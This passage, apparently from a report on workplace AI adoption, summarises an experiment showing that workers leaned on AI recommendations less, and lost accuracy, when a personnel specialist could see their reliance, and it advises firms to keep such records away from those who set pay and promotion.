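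Workers may change their behaviour if such records show their AI use to the people who judge them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers did 50 rounds of a categorisation task with AI recommendations. Workers who knew that a personnel specialist would see how much they relied on the AI did so 14% less often than other workers, who relied on it 30.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell. The effect lasted through all 50 rounds, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. A firm that wants accurate records should therefore keep them from the people who decide pay and promotion, and it will have to convince its staff that it does.
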